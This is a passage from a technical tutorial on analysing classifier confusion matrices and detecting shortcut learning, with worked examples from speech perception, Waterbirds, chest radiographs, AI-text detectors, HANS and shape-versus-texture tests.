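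The analyst should also choose the grouping without using the matrix. There are 32,767 ways to divide 16 classes into two groups, and the best of them will look meaningful even in random data. An analyst who finds a grouping by searching the matrix should test it on items that were not used to build the matrix.

When the experiment was repeated in 2005, the features ranked differently. *50 Years Late* (Lovitt and Allen, 2006) used recordings of 18 talkers and kept the results of 23 listeners. Nasality, affrication and duration survived noise about as well as in 1955, but voicing survived less well and place of articulation survived better. Listeners now confused f, th, s and sh with their voiced counterparts. Lovitt and Allen attribute the change to the talkers and listeners, since the women in 1955 had trained heavily and knew one another's voices. A pattern of confusions therefore depends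 on the test items and the people or models classifying them, as well as on the distortion.

### Resemblance and favoured labels

A large count in one cell can mean that two classes look alike to a model or that the model favours one of the labels. The biased choice model, which goes back to work by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce, gives each of these its own parameters. Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, states it in a form equivalent to

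P(j | i) = b_j s_ij / Σ_k b_k s_ik

Here P(j | i) is the probability of labeling an item of class i as j, and the bias b_j is the general preference for label j. The similarity s_ij is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when i = j.

For any two classes, the parameters follow from four cells of the normalised matrix:

s₁₂ = √[p₁₂ p₂₁ / (p₁₁ p₂₂)]

b₂ / b₁ = √[p₁₂ p₂₂ / (p₁₁ p₂₁)]

Suppose that two models, each with only two classes, both call 30% of class 1 items class 2.

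| | Class 2 items called 1 | Similarity | Bias towards 2 relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Second model | 2% | 0.09 | 4.6 |

The first model separates the classes poorly and has no bias towards either label, while the second separates them well but is biased towards label 2. In Miller and Nicely's matrix at −12 dB, the same formulas give p and k a similarity of 1.01, about as high as the underlying model allows, and a slight bias towards k. For m and n, they give a similarity of 0.56 and almost no bias.

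Nosofsky's reanalysis of an earlier experiment estimates response bias separately from the distance between sounds. Two people identified eight sounds by loudness, once with neutral payoffs and once with payoffs that encouraged a bias. The bias towards the quietest label relative to the loudest rose from about 1 to 53 for one person and from about 1 to 99 for the other. The estimated distance between the quietest and loudest sounds changed by only 25% and 18%, respectively.

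The model does not fit a classifier that swaps two classes. If a classifier calls 90% of each class by the other's name, the formula gives a similarity of 9, which is impossible because, without a bias, an item cannot resemble another class more than its own. A result well above 1 therefore points to a misapplied rule rather than resemblance. The model also cannot produce circular errors, as in matrix C, because it implies quasi-symmetry. *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data* (De Soete, 1984) tested ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of quasi-symmetry, so an analyst should check the fit before interpreting the parameters.

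Image classifiers often make lopsided errors of this kind. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed how people and networks responded to the twelve image distortions described earlier. For each pair of classes, they compared how often the first was mistaken for the second with how often the second was mistaken for the first. People's errors were asymmetric for 71% of pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points, while networks' errors were asymmetric for 54%, by an average of 14 points, and tended to fall into a few dominant classes. Training networks on distortions reduced the size of the asymmetries to the human level or below, but they still affected a smaller share of pairs than in people.

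The difference in size is more informative than the share of asymmetric pairs, which depends partly on how many cells contain errors. Caglar and colleagues counted a pair as asymmetric if its two rates differed at all, and in a finite sample they nearly always differ once there are any errors.

### Finding blocks in a large matrix

Blocks are easy to see only if similar classes are next to each other, and most software lists classes alphabetically or by number. Lovitt and Allen looked for the order of consonants that minimises

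W = Σ_i Σ_j |i − j| P(j | i)

where i and j are positions in the list. Each error adds more to W the further it lies from the diagonal, so a low W puts confused classes side by side. Sixteen consonants have about 21 trillion possible orders, so they discarded the obviously poor ones before comparing the rest. In both the 1955 and the 2005 data, the best order kept p, t and k together, and likewise m and n.

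With a hundred classes, clustering is more practical. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, treat the matrix as a network in which each class is a node and each type of error is an arrow from the true class to the predicted one. A standard algorithm then looks for the grouping with the highest modularity:

Q = (1/t) Σ (C_ij − r_i c_j / t), summed over all i and j in the same group

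Here C is the normalised matrix with its diagonal set to zero, r_i and c_j are its row and column totals, and t is the sum of all its cells. The term r_i c_j / t is the expected value of cell (i, j) if errors from every class were spread across the labels in the same proportions. A label that the model often predicts wrongly for every class therefore does not create a group by itself.

They applied this to networks learning CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They also built matrices for the inner layers by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Early in training, a few classes attracted most of the errors. Later, groups such as animals and trees emerged. The method also revealed an unexpected link between "flatfish" and "man". This could be due to pictures of anglers holding up their catch, or to a similarity in colour or outline. The natural next step would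 be to look at the misclassified pictures.

### Comparing with the same model before the shift

Models confuse similar classes even when the data have not changed. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026) merged speech sounds into broad classes and found the same two clusters of confused classes in all three of its speech recognition models. One joined plosives such as p with fricatives such as f, and the other joined vowels, diphthongs and semi-vowels. Earlier work had found the same clusters with a different input format. Anyone who first saw them in noisy recordings might wrongly blame the noise. The baseline for a matrix from shifted data is therefore the same model's matrix on data from the original source.

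*The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (Lu, Schormann and colleagues, 2019) introduced COOS-7, a dataset of 132,209 images of mouse cells, each with a fluorescent protein marking one of seven parts of the cell. A network called DeepLoc was trained to identify the marked part. One test set came from the same experimental plates as the training images, another from experiments on different days, and a third from a different day and a different microscope. The table shows how DeepLoc classified images of the early endosome, a small compartment that sorts material entering the cell.

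| Test images | Correct | Called endoplasmic reticulum | Called Golgi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plates | 98.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Different days | 75.6% | 17.7% | 5.2% |
| Different day and microscope | 68.4% | 7.8% | 23.5% |

With the different microscope, the network still classified more than 97% of every other class correctly. Its average error across the classes was only 5.4%, even though it missed nearly a third of one class.

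Comparing error rates with the baseline shows which confusions are new. The network misclassified 2.3% of peroxisomes as Golgi on the original plates and 2.2% on different days, so the shift did not cause that error. But it misclassified only 0.1% of peroxisomes as inner mitochondrial membrane on the original plates, compared with 5.4% on different days.

The biased choice model helps narrow down why the network misclassified the endosome images. If the network's bias towards the label "early endosome" had weakened and nothing else had changed, its errors should have gone to the other labels in the same proportions under both shifts. Instead, the most common wrong answer changed from endoplasmic reticulum to Golgi. A general bias towards "Golgi" would have increased this error in other classes too, yet the share of peroxisomes labelled Golgi fell to 1.0% with the different microscope. More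 likely, the endosome images had become more similar to Golgi images in the features the network uses. Lu and colleagues noticed differences in the typical appearance of this class and suggest changes in the cells or the illumination as possible causes.

### Frequency shortcuts

Comparing two matrices from one model can also show that the model does not need part of the input. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) used this comparison to look for frequency shortcuts. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that a network relies on to recognise a class.

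They trained networks on artificial images in four classes, each defined by certain frequency bands, and then removed two of the four bands from the test images. Their "relative confusion matrix" is the confusion difference matrix between the filtered and the original images. One class contained frequencies from all four bands. For two of the networks, accuracy on this class changed by only −1 and +1 percentage points, so these networks could recognise the class from only some of the frequencies that defined it.

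For photographs, the researchers ranked frequencies by how much removing each one harmed recognition of a given class. They kept the top 5% for that class and deleted the rest from every test image. Given only the zebra frequencies, a ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras. It also called 11.8% of the other images zebras, up from 0.2% before the filtering. A network that had defaulted to "zebra" would have given that answer equally often for zebras and other images. The gap suggests that the remaining patterns, which include stripes, distinguish zebras from other images. The increase in false positives suggests that the network needs little else to predict "zebra".

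A further test used horses, which have a zebra's shape without its stripes. The network labeled only 2 of 70 horse pictures "zebra", although across ten such pairs of related classes it chose the matching label 37% of the time. This is consistent with the network relying on stripes. However, the training classes also included oxen, which have plain coats and a similar build, so the horse result alone would not show that it did.

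Such a shortcut may not show up in the confusion matrix if the new data preserve the features it relies on. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found frequency shortcuts in convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet, most of which corresponded to textures. Models could use these shortcuts to do well on test sets that kept the textures, but the shortcuts hurt performance on drawings and other renditions.

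Even a clear block of confusions rarely identifies a single feature. For instance, people confuse some groups of sounds because the mouth looks alike when making them, but lipreading models seldom do. *The Lipreading Gap* (2026) suggests that the models may detect movements too subtle for people to see or may guess from the surrounding words, and the confusions fit both explanations. Telling such explanations apart requires an experiment that changes one feature at a time. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) does this by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring how far performance falls.

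## Tabulating predictions against a suspected shortcut

An analyst who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can record the shortcut feature for every test item and count how often the model makes each prediction for each value of that feature. The resulting table can reveal a shortcut that does not show up at all in the ordinary confusion matrix.

### A flat matrix from a consistent rule

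Suppose a model learns to read ten handwritten digits from images in which each digit has its own colour, so that every 0 is red, every 1 is blue, and so on. The test images use the same ten colours, but each image's colour is random. A model that follows colour alone will call every red image a 0. Only a tenth of the red images are 0s, so its accuracy is 10%, which is chance level. (If the digits had swapped colours instead, accuracy could have fallen to zero.)

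Each cell of the confusion matrix then holds about 10% of its row, and the mutual information between digit and prediction is 0 bits, as it would be if the model were guessing. But a second table, with colours in the rows, is perfectly diagonal because colour determines every prediction. The mutual information between colour and prediction is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

Real models usually mix cues. If a model follows colour on 70% of the images and the digit on the other 30%, its predictions match the digit 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 37% of the time and the colour 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 73% of the time, where 0.1 is the share of images that happen to have the colour their digit had in training. An accuracy of 37% looks like weak digit recognition unless the predictions are also compared with colour, which shows that the model followed colour on the images it got wrong.

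### The three-way table

The general method has four steps:

1. Label the suspected attribute for every test item, preferably without looking at the predictions.
2. Count the items for each combination of true class, attribute and prediction.
3. Within each true class, measure how much the prediction depends on the attribute.
4. Within each value of the attribute, measure how much the prediction depends on the true class.

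Conditional mutual information puts a number on the last two steps. With T for the true class, A for the attribute and P for the prediction, it is

I(P; A | T) = Σ_t Pr(T = t) · I(P; A among items of class t)

I(P; T | A) = Σ_a Pr(A = a) · I(P; T among items with attribute a)

Each is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each slice of the table.

| Measure | Always follows colour | Follows colour 70% of the time |
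|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match the digit | 10% | 37% |
| Predictions that match the colour | 100% | 73% |
| Information about the prediction from the digit | 0 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Information from the colour | 3.32 bits | 1.62 bits |
| Information from the digit, given the colour | 0 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Information from the colour, given the digit | 3.32 bits | 2.15 bits |

Given both the digit and the colour, 0.79 bits of uncertainty remain about the mixed model's prediction. This uncertainty is about which of the two cues determines the prediction on a given image.

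Conditioning matters most when class and attribute are still correlated in the test data. If a model classifies every digit correctly and ignores colour, tabulating its predictions against colour on the original training images would still give a diagonal table, because each digit there has only one colour. Given the digit, colour adds 0 bits of information about the prediction, which correctly indicates that the model isn't using colour. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes the same argument about a model's internal features. These can carry information about an attribute merely because both are related to the label, and conditioning on the label removes that indirect connection.

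However, a model that follows only colour would also score 0 bits on the coloured training images, so the test data must break the link between colour and label. *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (2021) offers a way to check this by calculating how much uncertainty about the label remains once the shortcut is known. If the full input determines the label, that uncertainty is 0 bits for the training images and 3.32 bits for the test images.

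A permutation test also works here if the analyst shuffles the attribute values only within each true class, which preserves the association between attribute and class.

### Bird type and background

A simpler version of the method is to make one confusion matrix for each value of the attribute. If the attribute doesn't affect the model's predictions and the items are otherwise alike, the normalised matrices should differ only by sampling noise.

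Waterbirds, a widely used dataset for studying shortcuts, suits this comparison well. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, and in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and tested the same birds on both backgrounds.

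| True class | On land, called landbird | On land, called waterbird | On water, called landbird | On water, called waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 99% | 1% | 78% | 22% |
| Waterbird | 54% | 46% | 9% | 91% |

Moving a waterbird from water to land halves the network's chance of recognising it. The birds are the same in both settings, so they cannot explain the drop.

Le and colleagues also varied the share of training birds on the less common background. The accuracies they report for the four groups are enough to calculate both conditional mutual informations for a test set with groups of equal size.

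| Training birds on the unusual background | Dependence on background, given the bird | Dependence on bird, given the background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 bits | 0.59 bits |
| 25% | 0.02 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 5% | 0.14 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 0% | 0.43 bits | 0.10 bits |

With the usual 5% of exceptions in the training set, the network still depends more on the bird than on the background, although it misclassifies more than half of the waterbirds on land. Background becomes the stronger influence only when the training set has no exceptions. The network trained without exceptions has an accuracy of 62%. Its ordinary confusion matrix contains only 0.04 bits of information, so it could be mistaken for a model that is mostly guessing, but the table of its predictions against background contains 0.38 bits.

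Newer kinds of network still have the problem. Le and colleagues' two vision transformers were right on about 65% of the images in their worst group, compared with 46% for the ResNet-18 and 70% for the best convolutional network. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained networks from scratch. Ordinary training then reached 88.8% accuracy on data like the training set but only 32.2% in the worst group. Their alternative learns what the images of each class look like as a whole and picks the class under which a new image is most probable. It scored 79.4% in the worst group, even though its training did not specify which attribute to avoid.

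Starting from a model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, such as CLIP, also helps. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for AFR, an existing correction method, when used with CLIP.

The background can affect a model's confidence even when the label stays the same. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, without any training on Waterbirds. Each model could decline to answer when its top two labels had similar scores, with a threshold meant to let it answer 80% of the time. In the group the models answered least often, the answer rate was 13 to 22 percentage points lower than in the test set as a whole, and swapping the background behind a bird changed the gap between the top two scores. A three-way table for a model that can decline therefore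 needs a "no answer" column, because accuracy on the answered images would not show this effect.

Sahoo and colleagues reduced the difference between groups to 4–6 points by using only the best label's score, but this raised overall error by 1.5–2.3 points. On another dataset, NICO++, the same change helped much less and raised error in the worst group by 5–7 points.

### Chest radiographs

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals. The study used 158,323 radiographs. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers trained a network on scans from both sites and measured its AUROC, the probability that a scan with pneumonia gets a higher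 score than one without.

| Test scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Both together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

Looking at each hospital separately conditions on the attribute. The network did much better on the pooled scans than at either hospital because, in nearly three-quarters of the pooled comparisons, the scan with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it comes from NIH. The network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

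The hospitals also differed in other ways, such as how readily their labels counted a scan as pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how they divided pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, AUROC was 0.739 on new scans from the same hospitals and 0.732 on scans from a third, in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on new scans from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the first comparison that the network uses a scan's hospital to predict pneumonia.

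When a suspected shortcut always matches the label, the three-way table cannot show which of the two a model relies on, because the cells where they disagree are empty. Many early detectors of COVID-19 learned from positive scans in one collection and negative scans in another, so the source of a scan matched its label perfectly, and no table of the original data could have separated the disease from the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on scans from new hospitals.

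They instead swapped the markers that label the left and right sides of the body between a positive and a negative scan. This moved the model's predictions towards the class in which each marker was more common, and the change was significantly larger than for randomly chosen image patches of the same size. Le and colleagues did something similar with photographs of skin lesions. In training, coloured patches appeared beside 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so they created the missing combination by inserting a patch into the malignant test images. This cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on those images from 57% to 37%.

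A model may still be able to use some shortcuts on scans from a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside data. If either is also related to the disease there, a model can keep some of its accuracy by relying on that feature instead of signs of the disease.

A more recent paper on radiographs, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), still describes the same weakness. It cites a comparison across four large collections in which no network design was consistently robust and the data mattered more than the design. It also cites a detector of collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on drains could miss the patients who still need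 a diagnosis.

Researchers now look for shortcuts in the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software that checks large collections and flags scans for people to review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each look for one kind of shortcut, and tests whether they can tell positive from negative scans. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

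### Detectors of AI-written text

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors of AI-written text on essays by people. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but 5.19% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. An ordinary confusion matrix would combine both groups in one "human" row, with a false alarm rate of about 34%, far from the rate for either group.

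People wrote all the essays, so these figures show only how predictions vary by group within one true class. The two groups also differ in age, topic, source and command of English, so several explanations remain possible. Liang and colleagues suspected predictable wording, which many detectors treat as a sign of AI. The average false alarm rate for the TOEFL essays dropped to 11.77% when they had ChatGPT give those essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the rate for the American essays rose to 56.65% when they had it simplify them.

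The first result is more convincing. The detectors could have flagged more of the simplified essays because ChatGPT was involved, but AI involvement can hardly explain why they flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after an AI had reworded them.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared two versions of the same manuscript instead of comparing different writers. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after a professional editor revised each one. The table covers some of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as free of AI writing.

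| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely, so "detectors penalise non-native writing" is too simple as a general rule. Log-rank flagged every text, so its errors are not evidence about style, which is why the comparison is needed as well as the error rate. The study measures how wording affects detection of non-native writers' texts and does not estimate the gap between native and non-native writers. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

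The gap may also depend on length. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported that its own product showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports of detectors flagging autistic writers, a group that few test sets would label.

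### Attributes that travel together

A model that seems to depend strongly on one attribute may depend instead on another that is correlated with it. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable scans taken in the emergency department from those taken on the inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored with inverted colours and carried distinctive text. A table of predictions by department would not show which of these differences a pneumonia detector had used.

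Even in Waterbirds, background does not fully explain the errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found that their model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water. One group of errors was landbirds that the model had wrongly labelled "medium size". About 94% of birds with that label were waterbirds, rising to nearly 100% for those with a lake in the background, so size and background together pushed the model towards predicting "waterbird".

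An analyst can add the second attribute to the table and look at the effect of each attribute while holding the other fixed. If the two always occur together, separating their effects requires editing the inputs or collecting new ones.

### Small groups

Every extra attribute divides the same items among more cells. With ten digits, ten colours and 1,000 test images, each combination of digit and colour has about ten images. By the approximation used earlier, chance alone adds about 0.58 bits to each conditional mutual information, ten times as much as for the ordinary confusion matrix.

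Error rates for single groups are also uncertain. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 images from that group. They include a Wilson interval, a range of plausible values that remains usable in small samples. For 5 errors in 25 images, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 39%.

Picking out the worst of many groups makes it more likely that a high error rate is due to chance. If 20 groups of 25 images all had a true error rate of 20%, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them showed an error rate of 36% or more. A high error rate in the worst group therefore needs confirming on new items, as does the most suspicious cell of a matrix.

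### Attributes that nobody has labelled

To build the three-way table, someone must first think of the attribute. Automatic methods, often called slice discovery, search for groups of items on which a model does badly. *HiBug2* (2025) divides most of them into two families. Some cluster the failures by their internal representations and then have a person or a captioning model describe each cluster. Others, including HiBug2, have a model tag every image with visible attributes and then look for combinations of tags with many errors.

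*ShortcutProbe* (2025) starts from something closer to a column of the confusion matrix, items from different true classes that the model has put in the same class, and learns which internal features they share. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the model's output probabilities. It generates images that the model confidently assigns to a class and has a second model describe them. On Waterbirds, the recurring descriptions were "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions and language models to propose associations that nobody anticipated.

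Researchers usually test such methods by hiding a known error group and checking whether the method finds it. Konforti and colleagues took the ten most typical members of the discovered group that best matched the known one, and counted how many belonged to the known group. The table gives the average share for ordinary networks.

| Method | Waterbirds | Faces (CelebA) | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) |
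|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Checking only a group's ten most typical members overstates how well the whole group matches a known error group. On Waterbirds, only 5% of all the images in Domino's matching groups belonged to the known error groups.

Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, scored 0.78 to 0.83 on Waterbirds, but it works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as wing colour, and then derive the class from them. For Waterbirds, those concepts included the background, so someone had already labelled the shortcut that the method found. Zhang et al. (2025) point out in *GH-ESD* that existing tests mostly use simplified spurious correlations like this one, which makes it hard to know how well the methods would find a shortcut that nobody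 suspects.

People also have to interpret the groups correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs that an object detector had done badly on and asked them to describe where it failed. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

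| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than a random selection of errors. Only a quarter of the groups that the two methods produced received equivalent descriptions from all three students who saw them. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the methods select for errors. A group might contain ten misclassified photographs of trains in snow even though the model recognises most trains in snow. To find out whether the model does worse on trains in snow, an analyst has to label snow in a fresh set of photographs, including those the model gets right, and build the table from them.

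## Test sets where the shortcut and the correct label disagree

When a suspected shortcut always agrees with the label in the existing data, researchers can build test items on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. For example, a model that uses shape should label an image of a cat with elephant skin "cat", while one that uses texture should label it "elephant". A wrong label that matches the shortcut's answer is therefore evidence that the model used the shortcut.

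The more classes a test has, the more strongly errors that match the shortcut's label suggest that the model used the shortcut. With 16 classes, an error with an unrelated cause would match the shortcut's label only about one time in 15, so a large share of matching errors is good evidence. With two classes, the shortcut's label is the only wrong answer, so every error matches it. A two-class test therefore needs controls, such as items on which the shortcut gives the right answer.

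### Word overlap in HANS

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. They built a test set called HANS around three versions of this rule, each of which fails on some sentences:

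- Lexical overlap, where every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence, where the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent, where the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

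The suspicion came from MNLI, a widely used training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Among the pairs with complete overlap, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so a model that always answered "entailment" for them would be right 89% of the time. About half of the contradicting pairs have a negation only in the first sentence, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not".

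For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not find the answer by judging which event is more plausible.

They then tested four models trained on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words of each sentence in order; SPINN, which uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence; and BERT, which was first trained on a large amount of general text. The HANS columns below are averages over the three heuristics.

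| Model | MNLI | HANS, correct answer "entailment" | HANS, correct answer "non-entailment" | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |

Overall accuracy is close to what random guessing would give, but the two rows of the confusion matrix are nearly identical, with almost everything in the "entailment" column. In BERT's matrix, the mutual information between the correct and predicted labels is about 0.02 bits. A model that always predicted "entailment" would produce much the same matrix. The MNLI scores rule out a constant answer, which would score only about a third because MNLI's three labels are about equally common.

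The models might instead default to "entailment" only on sentences as artificial as those in HANS. This narrower explanation is harder to exclude because every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the test cannot compare predictions with and without it. Still, a blanket default would not explain why BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs depends on the construction. It was 39% for pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues also cite Naik et al., who reduced the overlap in ordinary MNLI pairs by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence and likewise found signs of an overlap heuristic.

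People also found HANS fairly hard, but for different reasons than the models did. The 95 online workers who passed the attention checks were right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a similar group on MNLI. Their accuracy was 75% when the answer was "entailment" and 77% when it was not, so a shared preference for "entailment" cannot explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

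McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, after which BERT scored 100% on every part of the test. DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, as expected for a model without access to word order. BERT was evidently able to learn the distinction, but MNLI contained few examples that required it.

The improvement did not always extend to new constructions. When every passive in the added pairs was a non-entailment, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. It had probably learned another shortcut, treating the passive itself as a sign of non-entailment.

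Newer models can still pick up the overlap heuristic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small language models on MNLI pairs selected so that the amount of overlap predicted the correct label 99% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B scored 95.8% on test pairs where overlap indicated the correct label and 81.1% on a balanced set. Gemma 3 1B scored 93.7% and 82.3%.

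The balanced scores understate the problem, because overlap still gives the right answer for part of that set. If overlap is right for half of the pairs, and the models did equally well on such pairs in both tests, their accuracy on the other half was about 66% for Llama and 71% for Gemma. That is far better than the four older models did on HANS, but the scores are not directly comparable because Singh's pairs are natural sentences with varying amounts of overlap. The scores also come from single training runs, and results on HANS can vary considerably between runs.

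### Shape against texture

The best-known conflict test for images, which includes a cat with elephant skin, comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in the 16 everyday classes described earlier. They combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They left out the 80 images in which shape and texture came from the same class.

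All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly, so unfamiliar objects or textures could not explain the results. Ten people saw the same images and were told there was no right or wrong answer. The table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture, and gives the share of each.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
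| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The shape share rose from 22% to 81%, so the difference did not come from the networks' design alone.

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's labels, the average network matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so three-quarters of the answers matched neither. Restricting the choice to preselected classes raised the figures to 20% and 30%, but half of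 the answers still matched neither cue.

A model that guessed at random among the 16 classes would match the shape as often as the texture, and so would appear to rely on them equally. A table for a conflict test therefore needs a third column for answers that match neither cue.

The images are also open to criticism. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out that the texture in them includes colours and pieces of outline, and that it also covers the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The paper adds that people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

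*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture around an object, while leaving its outline unchanged, raised the models' shape scores. So part of the apparent texture bias depends on how much texture the image contains. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, although they considered those images harder to interpret.

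### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* applies the suppression method mentioned earlier to ordinary photographs instead of creating a conflict. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear. An edge-preserving smoothing filter reduces texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removes colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

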